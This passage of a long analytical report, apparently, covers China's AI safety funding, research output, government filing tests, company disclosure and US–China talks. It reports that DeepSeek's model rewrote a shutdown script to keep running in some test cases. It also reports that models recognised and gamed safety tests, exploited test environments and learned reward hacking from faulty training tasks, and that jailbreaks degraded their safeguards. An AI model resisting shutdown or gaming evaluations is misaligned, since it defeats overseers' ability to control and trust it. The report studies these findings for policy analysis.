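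Liu was frank about everything else. He expected AI to match him at his specialty within a year. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice" but to join the race. He was explaining his own motives and didn't discuss safety budgets. Still, in Zhang's translation, the pressure he describes comes from rival companies rather than a state target, which fits the company-led account.

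### State venture funds and police data

Public money can also influence private investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese government venture funds with private ones. The government funds invested across more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose, and private investors often invested in them after the government funds did.

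One explanation is that local officials know things about local companies that fund managers in Beijing or Shanghai don't. Other explanations are that small, weak companies have more room to grow, or that the same officials later sent them business. Whatever the reason, some private investors put money into Chinese AI because the government already had, so total private investment overstates how independent the industry is of the state.

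The state can also provide data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. A company with such a contract can often train its software on the police agency's surveillance video. Some agencies had many more cameras than others, so the economists could compare companies that had all won police contracts but gained access to very different amounts of video. After winning a contract, the companies with access to more video developed substantially more commercial software than the others. The prestige of working for the police can't easily explain the difference, because both groups had police contracts.

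Language models learn mainly from text and code, so police video is of little use for training them. The study is therefore good evidence about the surveillance companies of the 2010s but much weaker evidence about DeepSeek. The mechanism might apply again if hospitals, courts or ministries gave selected developers access to records that nobody else could get.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same three economists and Andrew Kao, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after episodes of unrest, and that the suppliers went on to develop more software. Police budgets count as *anquan* (safety or security) in Chinese, so a total of *anquan* spending would include these purchases, even though they paid for more capable AI and did nothing to make AI easier to control.

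### Grants, laboratories and company budgets

The National Natural Science Foundation funds a large part of China's university research. Its budget is more than 30 billion yuan a year, with no separate line for AI safety. The state has supported some safety work for years, as AI Safety in China mentioned "government funding for safety and alignment research" in the headline of its seventh issue, published before 2025. But there seems to be no public total for safety spending by the foundation or by the ministry programs that occasionally include a safety task, such as the industry ministry's tool for hardening models. A researcher could estimate a rough total from individual awards, but only by reading each project description.

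Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important state institution in the field. It co-authors roughly one in ten of China's frontier safety papers, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which compares Chinese institutions with foreign governments' AI safety institutes, the lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Its safety work includes SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests, and it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models.

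Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has argued since 2024 for a "45-degree line", on which capability and safety rise together. By that standard, a laboratory could justify spending half its effort on safety. How his laboratory divides its budget is not public, and even a leading share of the country's safety papers could come from a small part of a large institution.

Zhou also influences the rules as chair of the AI safety working group at a national standards body. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", AI Safety in China reported. His vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. The position gives a safety researcher unusually direct access to policy, though other members may care more about security than safety (*anquan* means both).

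Beijing has several institutions of its own, including, since 2024, an institute for AI safety and governance. The national association that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment gives its English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a research network. Its members are existing institutions, so its creation is not evidence of new money for research.

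In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, attended the launch. According to the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centers where safety researchers share working space. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers. Its budget also does not appear to be public.

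Companies disclose even less, and a department's name can mislead. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Seed, which builds its models. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes work that is nearly all finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating data. Good data can make a model safer, but it also makes the model better at everything else, so an outsider can't divide the cost between safety and capability.

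The best available figure for safety staff is a rough guess. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, or 25 to 50 across five companies. They were seeking donations to address the shortage, which gave them a reason to describe it as large, and they presumably left out the many employees who filter political content. Their estimate does fit Asia Society's conclusion from the conference that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority.

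### From 15 papers a month to 57

Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organization, publishes the standard count of Chinese safety papers. Its July 2026 report found 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities.

Concordia counts only technical papers relevant to the most advanced models, not everything labelled *anquan*. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier edition, lists examples such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. This selection mostly avoids the translation problem, but someone still has to decide whether a paper on, for example, defending a chatbot against trick questions is about frontier risk. That edition counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups, loosely defined as those that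 wrote a substantial portion of the papers. Monthly output therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. The number of key groups also rose, though part of that increase could come from a change in Concordia's threshold.

Anything unusual about April, such as a conference deadline, seems unlikely to explain much, because The Cognitive Revolution gives Concordia's figure for mid-2026 as 50 to 60 papers a month, up from a couple a month in 2023.

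A bigger difficulty is that AI research as a whole has been growing. If Chinese papers on AI capabilities also quadrupled, safety kept the same share of researchers' attention. The comparison with other countries is even less certain. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. China has already caught up if the low figure is right, but is several times behind if the high one is.

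Even with these problems, the paper counts make it hard to believe that crowding-out shrank safety research, which grew while Beijing was promoting AI adoption with percentage targets and deadlines. It may have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise, but a count of papers can't show that. The growth came mostly from universities, where a safety paper helps a career as much as any other paper does. The signs are less encouraging at companies, where staff time spent on safety could go into the next model instead.

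### Working outside an institution

In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes's summary of the essay, China has little philanthropy for such work and few established full-time jobs outside universities and companies. A researcher can start a business selling safety services, but then depends on finding paying customers. Corvino also argues that the rules for nonprofits favor established institutions.

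Charitable donations in China are large, but Corvino says hardly any Chinese donors are interested in AI safety. *Giving China 2024*, a survey that EconoTimes cites, estimated that social organizations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, about three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, with no separate figure for AI safety. One-thousandth of the research donations would be 14.6 million yuan, enough to pay a few dozen researchers, so a handful of interested Chinese donors could transform the field.

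Foreign donors face legal obstacles. Under China's law on overseas nonprofits, a foreign organization must either register an office in the country or carry out temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Money for temporary activities has to pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner has to keep separate accounts for it. A foreign foundation therefore can't send a grant directly to a graduate student, and independent researchers have no institution to receive the money for them.

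Domestic charities have more freedom, within political limits. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added a statement that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A charity could fund research on deceptive models without trouble from this clause, but it would probably hesitate to fund a critical study of how the government uses AI.

CMLKevin and Sun, who work independently, run one of China's larger AI safety communities, and many of the students on their courses work at AI companies. They want to check the practice tasks that data suppliers sell to developers. A model trained on a faulty task can learn reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. CMLKevin and Sun say that two-thirds of the tasks in one set released by the electronics company Xiaomi leaked information through their code's change history. Employees told them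 that project leaders preferred to put senior researchers on capabilities and thought delays too costly.

Their solution is to place their own staff inside the companies, which would give them access that few professors have. They also plan to publish regular reports on the faults they find. But the companies could withdraw that access if a report embarrassed them, and the group would have to take that into account when deciding what to publish.

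Concordia is evidence that organizations outside the universities can survive. It does not criticize anyone very harshly, but it publishes, in both Chinese and English, comparisons of Chinese and foreign models, and The Cognitive Revolution found no sign that the authorities had objected.

### Whether state support narrows the questions

Labenz calls America's safety nonprofits a strength worth keeping, because in the United States a few eccentric people can persuade one rich patron to support an unpopular idea for a decade. He thinks most of the Western field began that way. In China, professors with ordinary academic careers do the same work. They are less vulnerable to one donor changing their mind, and they have students, computers and a way to join standards committees.

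They are not especially timid in their choice of topics. The Cognitive Revolution lists Chinese papers on models that copy themselves, models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and the gap between a model's polite answers and what it represents internally. These papers would be hard to explain if officials wanted safety research to mean only censorship.

However, many of them closely resemble earlier or parallel work by American and British groups. That could reflect good judgment about what matters, or a career system in which a new benchmark on an established topic is the surest way to publish. Slow theoretical work does worse under such a system. One small Chinese group that uses mathematical logic to study what happens to an AI's goals when its understanding of the world changes has said that a lack of money is holding it back. American universities also favor publishable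 topics, but researchers there who have unusual ideas can seek support elsewhere.

Politics also narrows the questions researchers ask. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years amid rivalry with China. The professor said it was "too political". The professor and colleagues didn't discuss the probability of human extinction over lunch either, and the professor wondered whether Americans really did. One conversation is weak evidence, but it is easy to see why a researcher at a state university would rather test models than argue in public about whether China should stop building them.

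More independent funding would only partly fix this, because censorship applies to everyone, whoever pays them. Liu worked for a private company that began without state money, and he still stopped in the middle of a thought. Private money would do more for research that is unfashionable but not censored, such as mathematical logic.

Some of the narrowness comes from researchers' own interests and training rather than from money or censorship. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese safety researchers mostly want models that follow clear rules and reliably accept correction, and are less interested in giving a model good character. Its host, Nathan Labenz, repeatedly asked whether anyone was working on an AI with Confucian values. One professor told him that they were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

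State institutions seem reasonably well suited to supporting technical work on today's models, and their support is probably more stable than a Chinese charity's could be. They are less suited to supporting research with a low chance of success or anything that touches on the government's own conduct. The Tsinghua hub could slightly broaden the range of research if its foreign visitors can pursue their own questions.

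## Government safety tests, company disclosure and outside evaluations

China makes developers test public chatbots before launch, mostly for forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful content and hardly at all for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Most results stay private. Of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers, only nine came with published safety results by launch. In the second half of 2026, some of these companies took more visible steps to address dangerous capabilities as their models got better at hacking.

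### How a developer files a model

Rules from 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that could shape public opinion, a category that in practice covers nearly any public chatbot. SESEC explains that a technical document from early 2024 set the assessment criteria. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard built on that document, took effect in November 2025.

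The developer does much of the testing itself, starting with the training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, it checks a random sample, and it must avoid the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it checks the data again and filters what is left. A reviewer must approve every human-labeled example used to teach the model safe behavior.

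The developer then tests the model. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke bad answers, and it has to update the bank at least once a month, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The model should refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, so refusing everything is not a way to pass. A guide from the vendor Tech Jack Solutions adds sample sizes to the standard's thresholds:

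| What the developer checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| An automated scan of 10% of the training data | More than 98% acceptable |
| Answers to 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |

Finally, the developer applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and officials in Beijing make the final decision.

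The 90 percent pass mark is fairly lenient. If the 1,000 questions covered the 31 risks evenly, a model could fail every question about three of them and still pass. Officials would presumably reject a model that failed every question about overthrowing the government, even if its overall score was above 90 percent.

### What the 31 risks cover

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 document that AGORA reproduces in English, sorts its 31 risks into five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", a group that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offenses such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as the right to privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers. None of the 31 is about whether a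 model can break into a computer, help someone make a pathogen or resist being shut down.

Many of these risks would worry regulators anywhere, so filing is more than censorship, but political content comes first. The China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the standard's drafters helped write. Some test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity".

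The group also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs on Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programs but also praised the government. This is only one question, but it suggests the political part of the training works.

CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) likewise traces the standards to leaders' concern about content the Party finds objectionable. Developers of frontier models still face no mandatory test for dangerous capabilities, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

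### CAICT's voluntary tests

Developers can also volunteer for tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. At first the tests covered some unusual subjects, including a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* that by early 2025 the published results covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. All 15 models in that round hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time.

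CAICT's next published tests had more worrying results. In 2025 it tested the coding ability of 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In 9.5 percent of cases the code could do real harm unchanged. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to trick them.

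A state body found and published these problems, which counts in favor of the mandate account. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT leaves the models' names out of most of its results. Customers therefore often can't tell which model did worst.

In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. This is a big change, because three months earlier CAICT had called loss of control a medium-to-low priority. However, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and it was unclear, according to AI Safety in China, when CAICT would run the rest. The first results of the year were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These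 agents seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

In July 2026 one of the industry ministry's research centers invited companies and experts to help build another benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing documents have the same number of risks and categories, and the research center helped draft the filing standard, so much of the list may be the same.

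### Passing without becoming safer

Developers have a strong incentive to file because filing gives a service legal access to the Chinese market, and dozens of cities also pay them for each filing. CAICT's tests are optional and offer a smaller reward. For the 2026 round, companies registered their models for testing in June and July, and CAICT promised them certificates to show customers. If CAICT keeps leaving names out of most results, companies can advertise good results without disclosing bad ones.

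A developer could pass the filing test without making its model much safer. The standard recommends using the question bank to improve the model and then retesting it, which tunes the model to the test. The problem is worse because the developer can write the questions. Frequent updates to the bank help, but new questions may closely resemble old ones.

The standard's 90 percent mark applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so a developer can't pass by putting a filter in front of an unsafe model.

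CAICT's findings show that a model can do well on ordinary questions but badly when testers try to manipulate it. Harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled under such attempts. In a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, CAICT also found that 6 percent of the reasoning produced by DeepSeek's R1 fell into sensitive categories, which testers could miss if they checked only the final answers.

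Companies also help write the tests. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax were among the organizations that drafted the filing standard. They know better than most officials how models fail, so excluding them would probably make the standard worse. But they also have an interest in a test they can pass, and dangerous capabilities would be among the most expensive things to test.

### Enforcement in bursts

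Official attention to AI safety often comes in waves. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about malicious plugins and hidden instructions on web pages. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's mascot. The phrase got more than a million views on one social network. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide to using the agent safely.

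The agencies responded quickly to a real problem, but they mostly gave advice, and only after the agent was already popular. The product removals that Brian Tse cites as a sign of Beijing's seriousness also came from a special campaign. Campaigns work best on problems that inspectors can see, such as an app released without the required filing, and are badly suited to a model that seems safe until someone asks it to write malware.

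It is unclear how closely companies follow the rules between campaigns. In its introduction to the filing standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says the country's AI rules suffer from weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the filing standard, has said that regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It relies mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government promptly.

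The public can't always read the standards. China issued the filing standard in April 2025 but didn't post it until the end of June. It also issued two related standards in April, on training data and labelling, and CSET still couldn't find the full text of either in December.

### 857 releases and 31 safety results

The best numbers on company disclosure come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. It looked for published safety results for every model that nine leading Chinese developers released from 2021 to September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (Zhipu). The main counts come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and SecurityLab gives the number published after launch:

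| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results published by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Results published, timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Everything else | 13 | 1.5% |

The last group presumably consists of releases with some safety information but no result for that particular model. The 16 late ones had a median delay of 42 days, and the longest delay was 349 days. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because many people may have downloaded them by then.

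Only four of the nine documents published by launch covered how the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The nine developers made 857 releases, or about 95 each, and few companies build 95 important models in under six years. Many of these releases must be small versions or minor updates, for which a separate safety report would be excessive. The count also starts in 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests. If only one release in ten was a major model and all 31 results were for major models, the rate would be 36 percent. Even on these generous assumptions, only about one major model in ten would have had results by launch.

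SemiAnalysis counted only what the public can see, so its count doesn't show that companies skipped testing. Every public chatbot that went through filing has test results in a government office, and the company may have run more tests for its own use. Public results still matter, because no one outside the company and the government can check a secret test.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are among the most capable models, yet 93 percent of their releases had no published results. That is only slightly below the share for all releases, so companies don't seem to have concentrated their disclosures on the models that most needed them.

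### Promises and departments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments that included red-teaming. The signatories included at least five of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "surprising consensus" with American developers about safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagrees. He notes that ten of the 17 also helped with the filing standard, and thinks they probably understand "safety" much as the Party does, with politics first.

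The two readings are compatible, since an engineer can worry about both biological weapons and the censors. But the promises don't seem to have led the companies to publish much evidence. If signing had changed their habits, the most capable models released since then should have come with more published results than were counted.

In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed laboratory set up a department for alignment and preparedness, according to an internal email described in TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department works on safety tests, keeping agents within their authorized limits, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This work is much closer to frontier safety than that of the data department ByteDance reportedly created in August.

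Some of the new department's staff are moving from an existing team, so it may not add many safety staff. Its head reports to the head of Seed, who is also responsible for making the models more capable. This gives safety staff direct access to the person who decides on releases, but little independence. Seed also plans to work more with outside evaluators, and published results from them would be the easiest way to tell whether the department matters.

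### DeepSeek pays for a test

DeepSeek paid Tse's organization, Concordia AI, to test one of its main models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, compares the model with its previous version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The general result is reassuring about what the model can do and less so about how well its safeguards hold. In all five areas that Concordia tested, DeepSeek's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models:

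| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and could help with laboratory problems |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Worse at hiding its attempts than the previous version; avoids harmful persuasion more often, but still less than other models |
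| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long |

The exception is shutdown, where DeepSeek's model rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra protections around the model) and in 12 percent with them. Determined attempts to get around the safeguards also lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

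The shutdown figures are hard to interpret because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown test. The 40 percent figure might be too low if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or too high if it treated the scenario as a story and acted out the dramatic part. Concordia warns readers to be careful with these results, and there is no obvious way to correct them. The model also sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

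Neo Research also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. This kind of gaming is not unique to Chinese models, but it makes a pass on any government safety test less informative.

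### How independent was it?

Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and did not review, change or veto the findings. This arrangement was much better than the one for the Hanxin chip review, in which some of the judges came from the program paying for it. The report also includes findings that are unflattering to DeepSeek, such as the shutdown result.

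The arrangement still has limits. DeepSeek chose the tester and can choose a friendlier one next time. Concordia sells advice on AI safety, so it has some reason to avoid a reputation for embarrassing clients. It tested the model only by sending it questions and tasks, so it couldn't examine the model's training or any stronger model that only DeepSeek's staff use. If the "0813" in the model's name means August 13, the report came out about 15 weeks later, too late to affect the release.

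Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety comes from one fairly small organization, Concordia. It publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and the standard count of Chinese safety papers, and it has now tested DeepSeek's model too. This isn't Concordia's fault, but a second tester with different clients would make all of this evidence more convincing.

### Are American developers better?

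American companies probably disclose more about safety than Chinese ones, but it is hard to say how much more. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish long safety documents alongside their major models, and hardly any Chinese developer does. However, SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so there is no American figure to compare with its 3.6 percent. American companies also release small versions and minor updates, and counting all of them would make their record look worse too.

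Tests of the models allow a more direct comparison. CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Concordia, which has no such motive, also found weaknesses in the safeguards of a different Chinese model.

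The gap in release practices may be narrowing. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to the best American models at hacking. On one test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, it trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's hacking scores and held back its weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated it. Of the releases SemiAnalysis looked at, GLM-5.3's came closest to including a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

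OpenAI and Anthropic were stricter than Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that both companies require organizations to register before using their most capable models to find security exploits. They can keep this requirement for as long as they want, while Z.ai's precaution lasted two weeks, after which anyone could download the model.

### Open weights and openness about risk

Chinese developers are more open than American ones in one respect, the release of model weights. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open-source, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, and Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. Stanford HAI notes that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, released the weights of some of its best ones.

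Open weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. DeepSeek can't take back a downloaded model the way an American company can close the account of a tester it dislikes. A professor or a foreign government can therefore run the same model repeatedly and publish the results. Researchers at Peking University, for example, found that a harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 into reasoning that never ended.

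But the weights don't show what a developer knew about the risks when it released them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complains that outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek safety-tested version 3.2. The article says that model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Its concern is that a later one will be, and that nobody will find out until it is too late to recall. It cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

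DeepSeek's disclosures about its training data are similarly incomplete. The company has said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company doesn't make clear whether it collected data such as e-books itself or took them from existing datasets.

Open weights also weaken the developer's safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. In Concordia's shutdown test, the result for DeepSeek's model was 12 percent with guardrails and 40 percent without them. Publishing the weights helps outsiders study a model but also makes its risks harder to control, so it is a poor substitute for publishing safety results.

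Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two Chinese legal scholars at Tongji University, think open-source models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They want a permanent center to assess the risks of open models, with the strictest treatment for highly capable ones. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were already warning in July 2026 that regulation might soon change.

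### Why Chinese developers publish so little

State incentives explain what companies test better than they explain how little companies publish. Developers control content because filing rewards them for it. Officials get the results privately and don't require publication, so a company gains nothing with the regulator by publishing them and may embarrass itself. But no target forbids a company from testing for biological risks or telling the public about them. This looks more like neglect than like companies sacrificing safety to meet growth targets.

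Comparing the companies also doesn't support the crowding-out account. Z.ai has taken large investments from city governments, and it came closest to a proper assessment. DeepSeek began without state money and was among the companies criticized for saying too little. If state money were the main problem, one would expect the opposite, though two companies are far too few to prove anything.

Commercial pressure better explains the speed of releases, since a developer in a price war doesn't want to wait weeks for test results while a competitor launches. But competition alone can't explain the difference in disclosure between the two countries, because OpenAI and Anthropic also compete fiercely and still publish safety documents. American customers, journalists and employees have come to expect these documents, and their Chinese counterparts may ask for them less.

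The third explanation is that Chinese models have been behind the frontier. A developer that is months behind can reasonably think that if its model could cause a catastrophe, a more capable American model would already have done so. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. The argument is flawed because the American model was probably running with its developer's safeguards, while the Chinese one may be running without any on a computer its developer doesn't control. A busy company could still find it convincing.

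Capability lag also fits the timing best. Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights when the model became nearly as good at hacking as American models, and within about three months ByteDance had set up its department and DeepSeek had published an outside assessment. Foreign criticism may have contributed, because ByteDance's email became public four days after Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's count. But a company would probably need more than four days to plan a department. Capability lag does not fit the reasoning models as well, because only 7 percent of those releases came with results. If companies disclosed more as their models became more dangerous, that share should have been higher.

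On balance, the record until mid-2026 fits the company-led account's prediction that firms would do little more than registration requires. Content rules determined most of the testing, competition kept releases fast, and the lag made dangerous capabilities seem like a problem for others. The changes since then are promising, but they involve only three companies and cover only a few months.

A Chinese model that matches the strongest American ones would be a much harder test. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that Beijing already has the means to control such a release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes. The developer might release the model with little interference, the government might give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or the state and the laboratory might keep it to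 themselves. Under the third, outsiders would hear only rumors and lose the ability to test the model themselves, which has been the best check on Chinese developers so far.

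## China's record in international coordination on AI risk

China has joined several international statements about AI risk and has agreed more than once to hold talks with the United States. Neither country has accepted a limit on frontier AI that the other could verify. Several of the reported agreements between them are known only from one government's account of a private conversation.

### Joint texts and one-sided accounts

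In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised cooperation, but it did not require anyone to test models or report accidents.

China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. It did sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, so China's signature is weak evidence of how concerned it is about catastrophic risk.

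| Date | Meeting | Who published the result | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | All signatories, jointly | Warning of catastrophic harm; general promise to cooperate |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Each side separately | None beyond interest in more talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | White House | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
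| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | China formally, Americans in interviews | AI dialogue between the governments |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | New body based in Shanghai |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | United States | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Each side separately | "Joint guardrails", without details |

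The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or project. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China's delegation came mainly from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship.

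The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the firmest result so far. The White House announced it, but Chinese experts also treat it as settled. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend it to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for assessing risk, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026). After Lima, China and the United States held no formal talks on AI risk until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

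After that visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced a new dialogue between the governments. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to set them up while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists, and could begin within four to eight weeks. In September, Axios reported that after the next summit the United States had announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Announcing a dialogue twice in four months suggests that the first announcement had produced little progress.

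Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) compares the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record adds little. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, it includes a line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that phrase is vague. Voice of America reported that no written statement included the agreement Bessent described. The leaders may well have agreed on it, but neither government could later point to a text to hold the other to it.

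### The World AI Cooperation Organization

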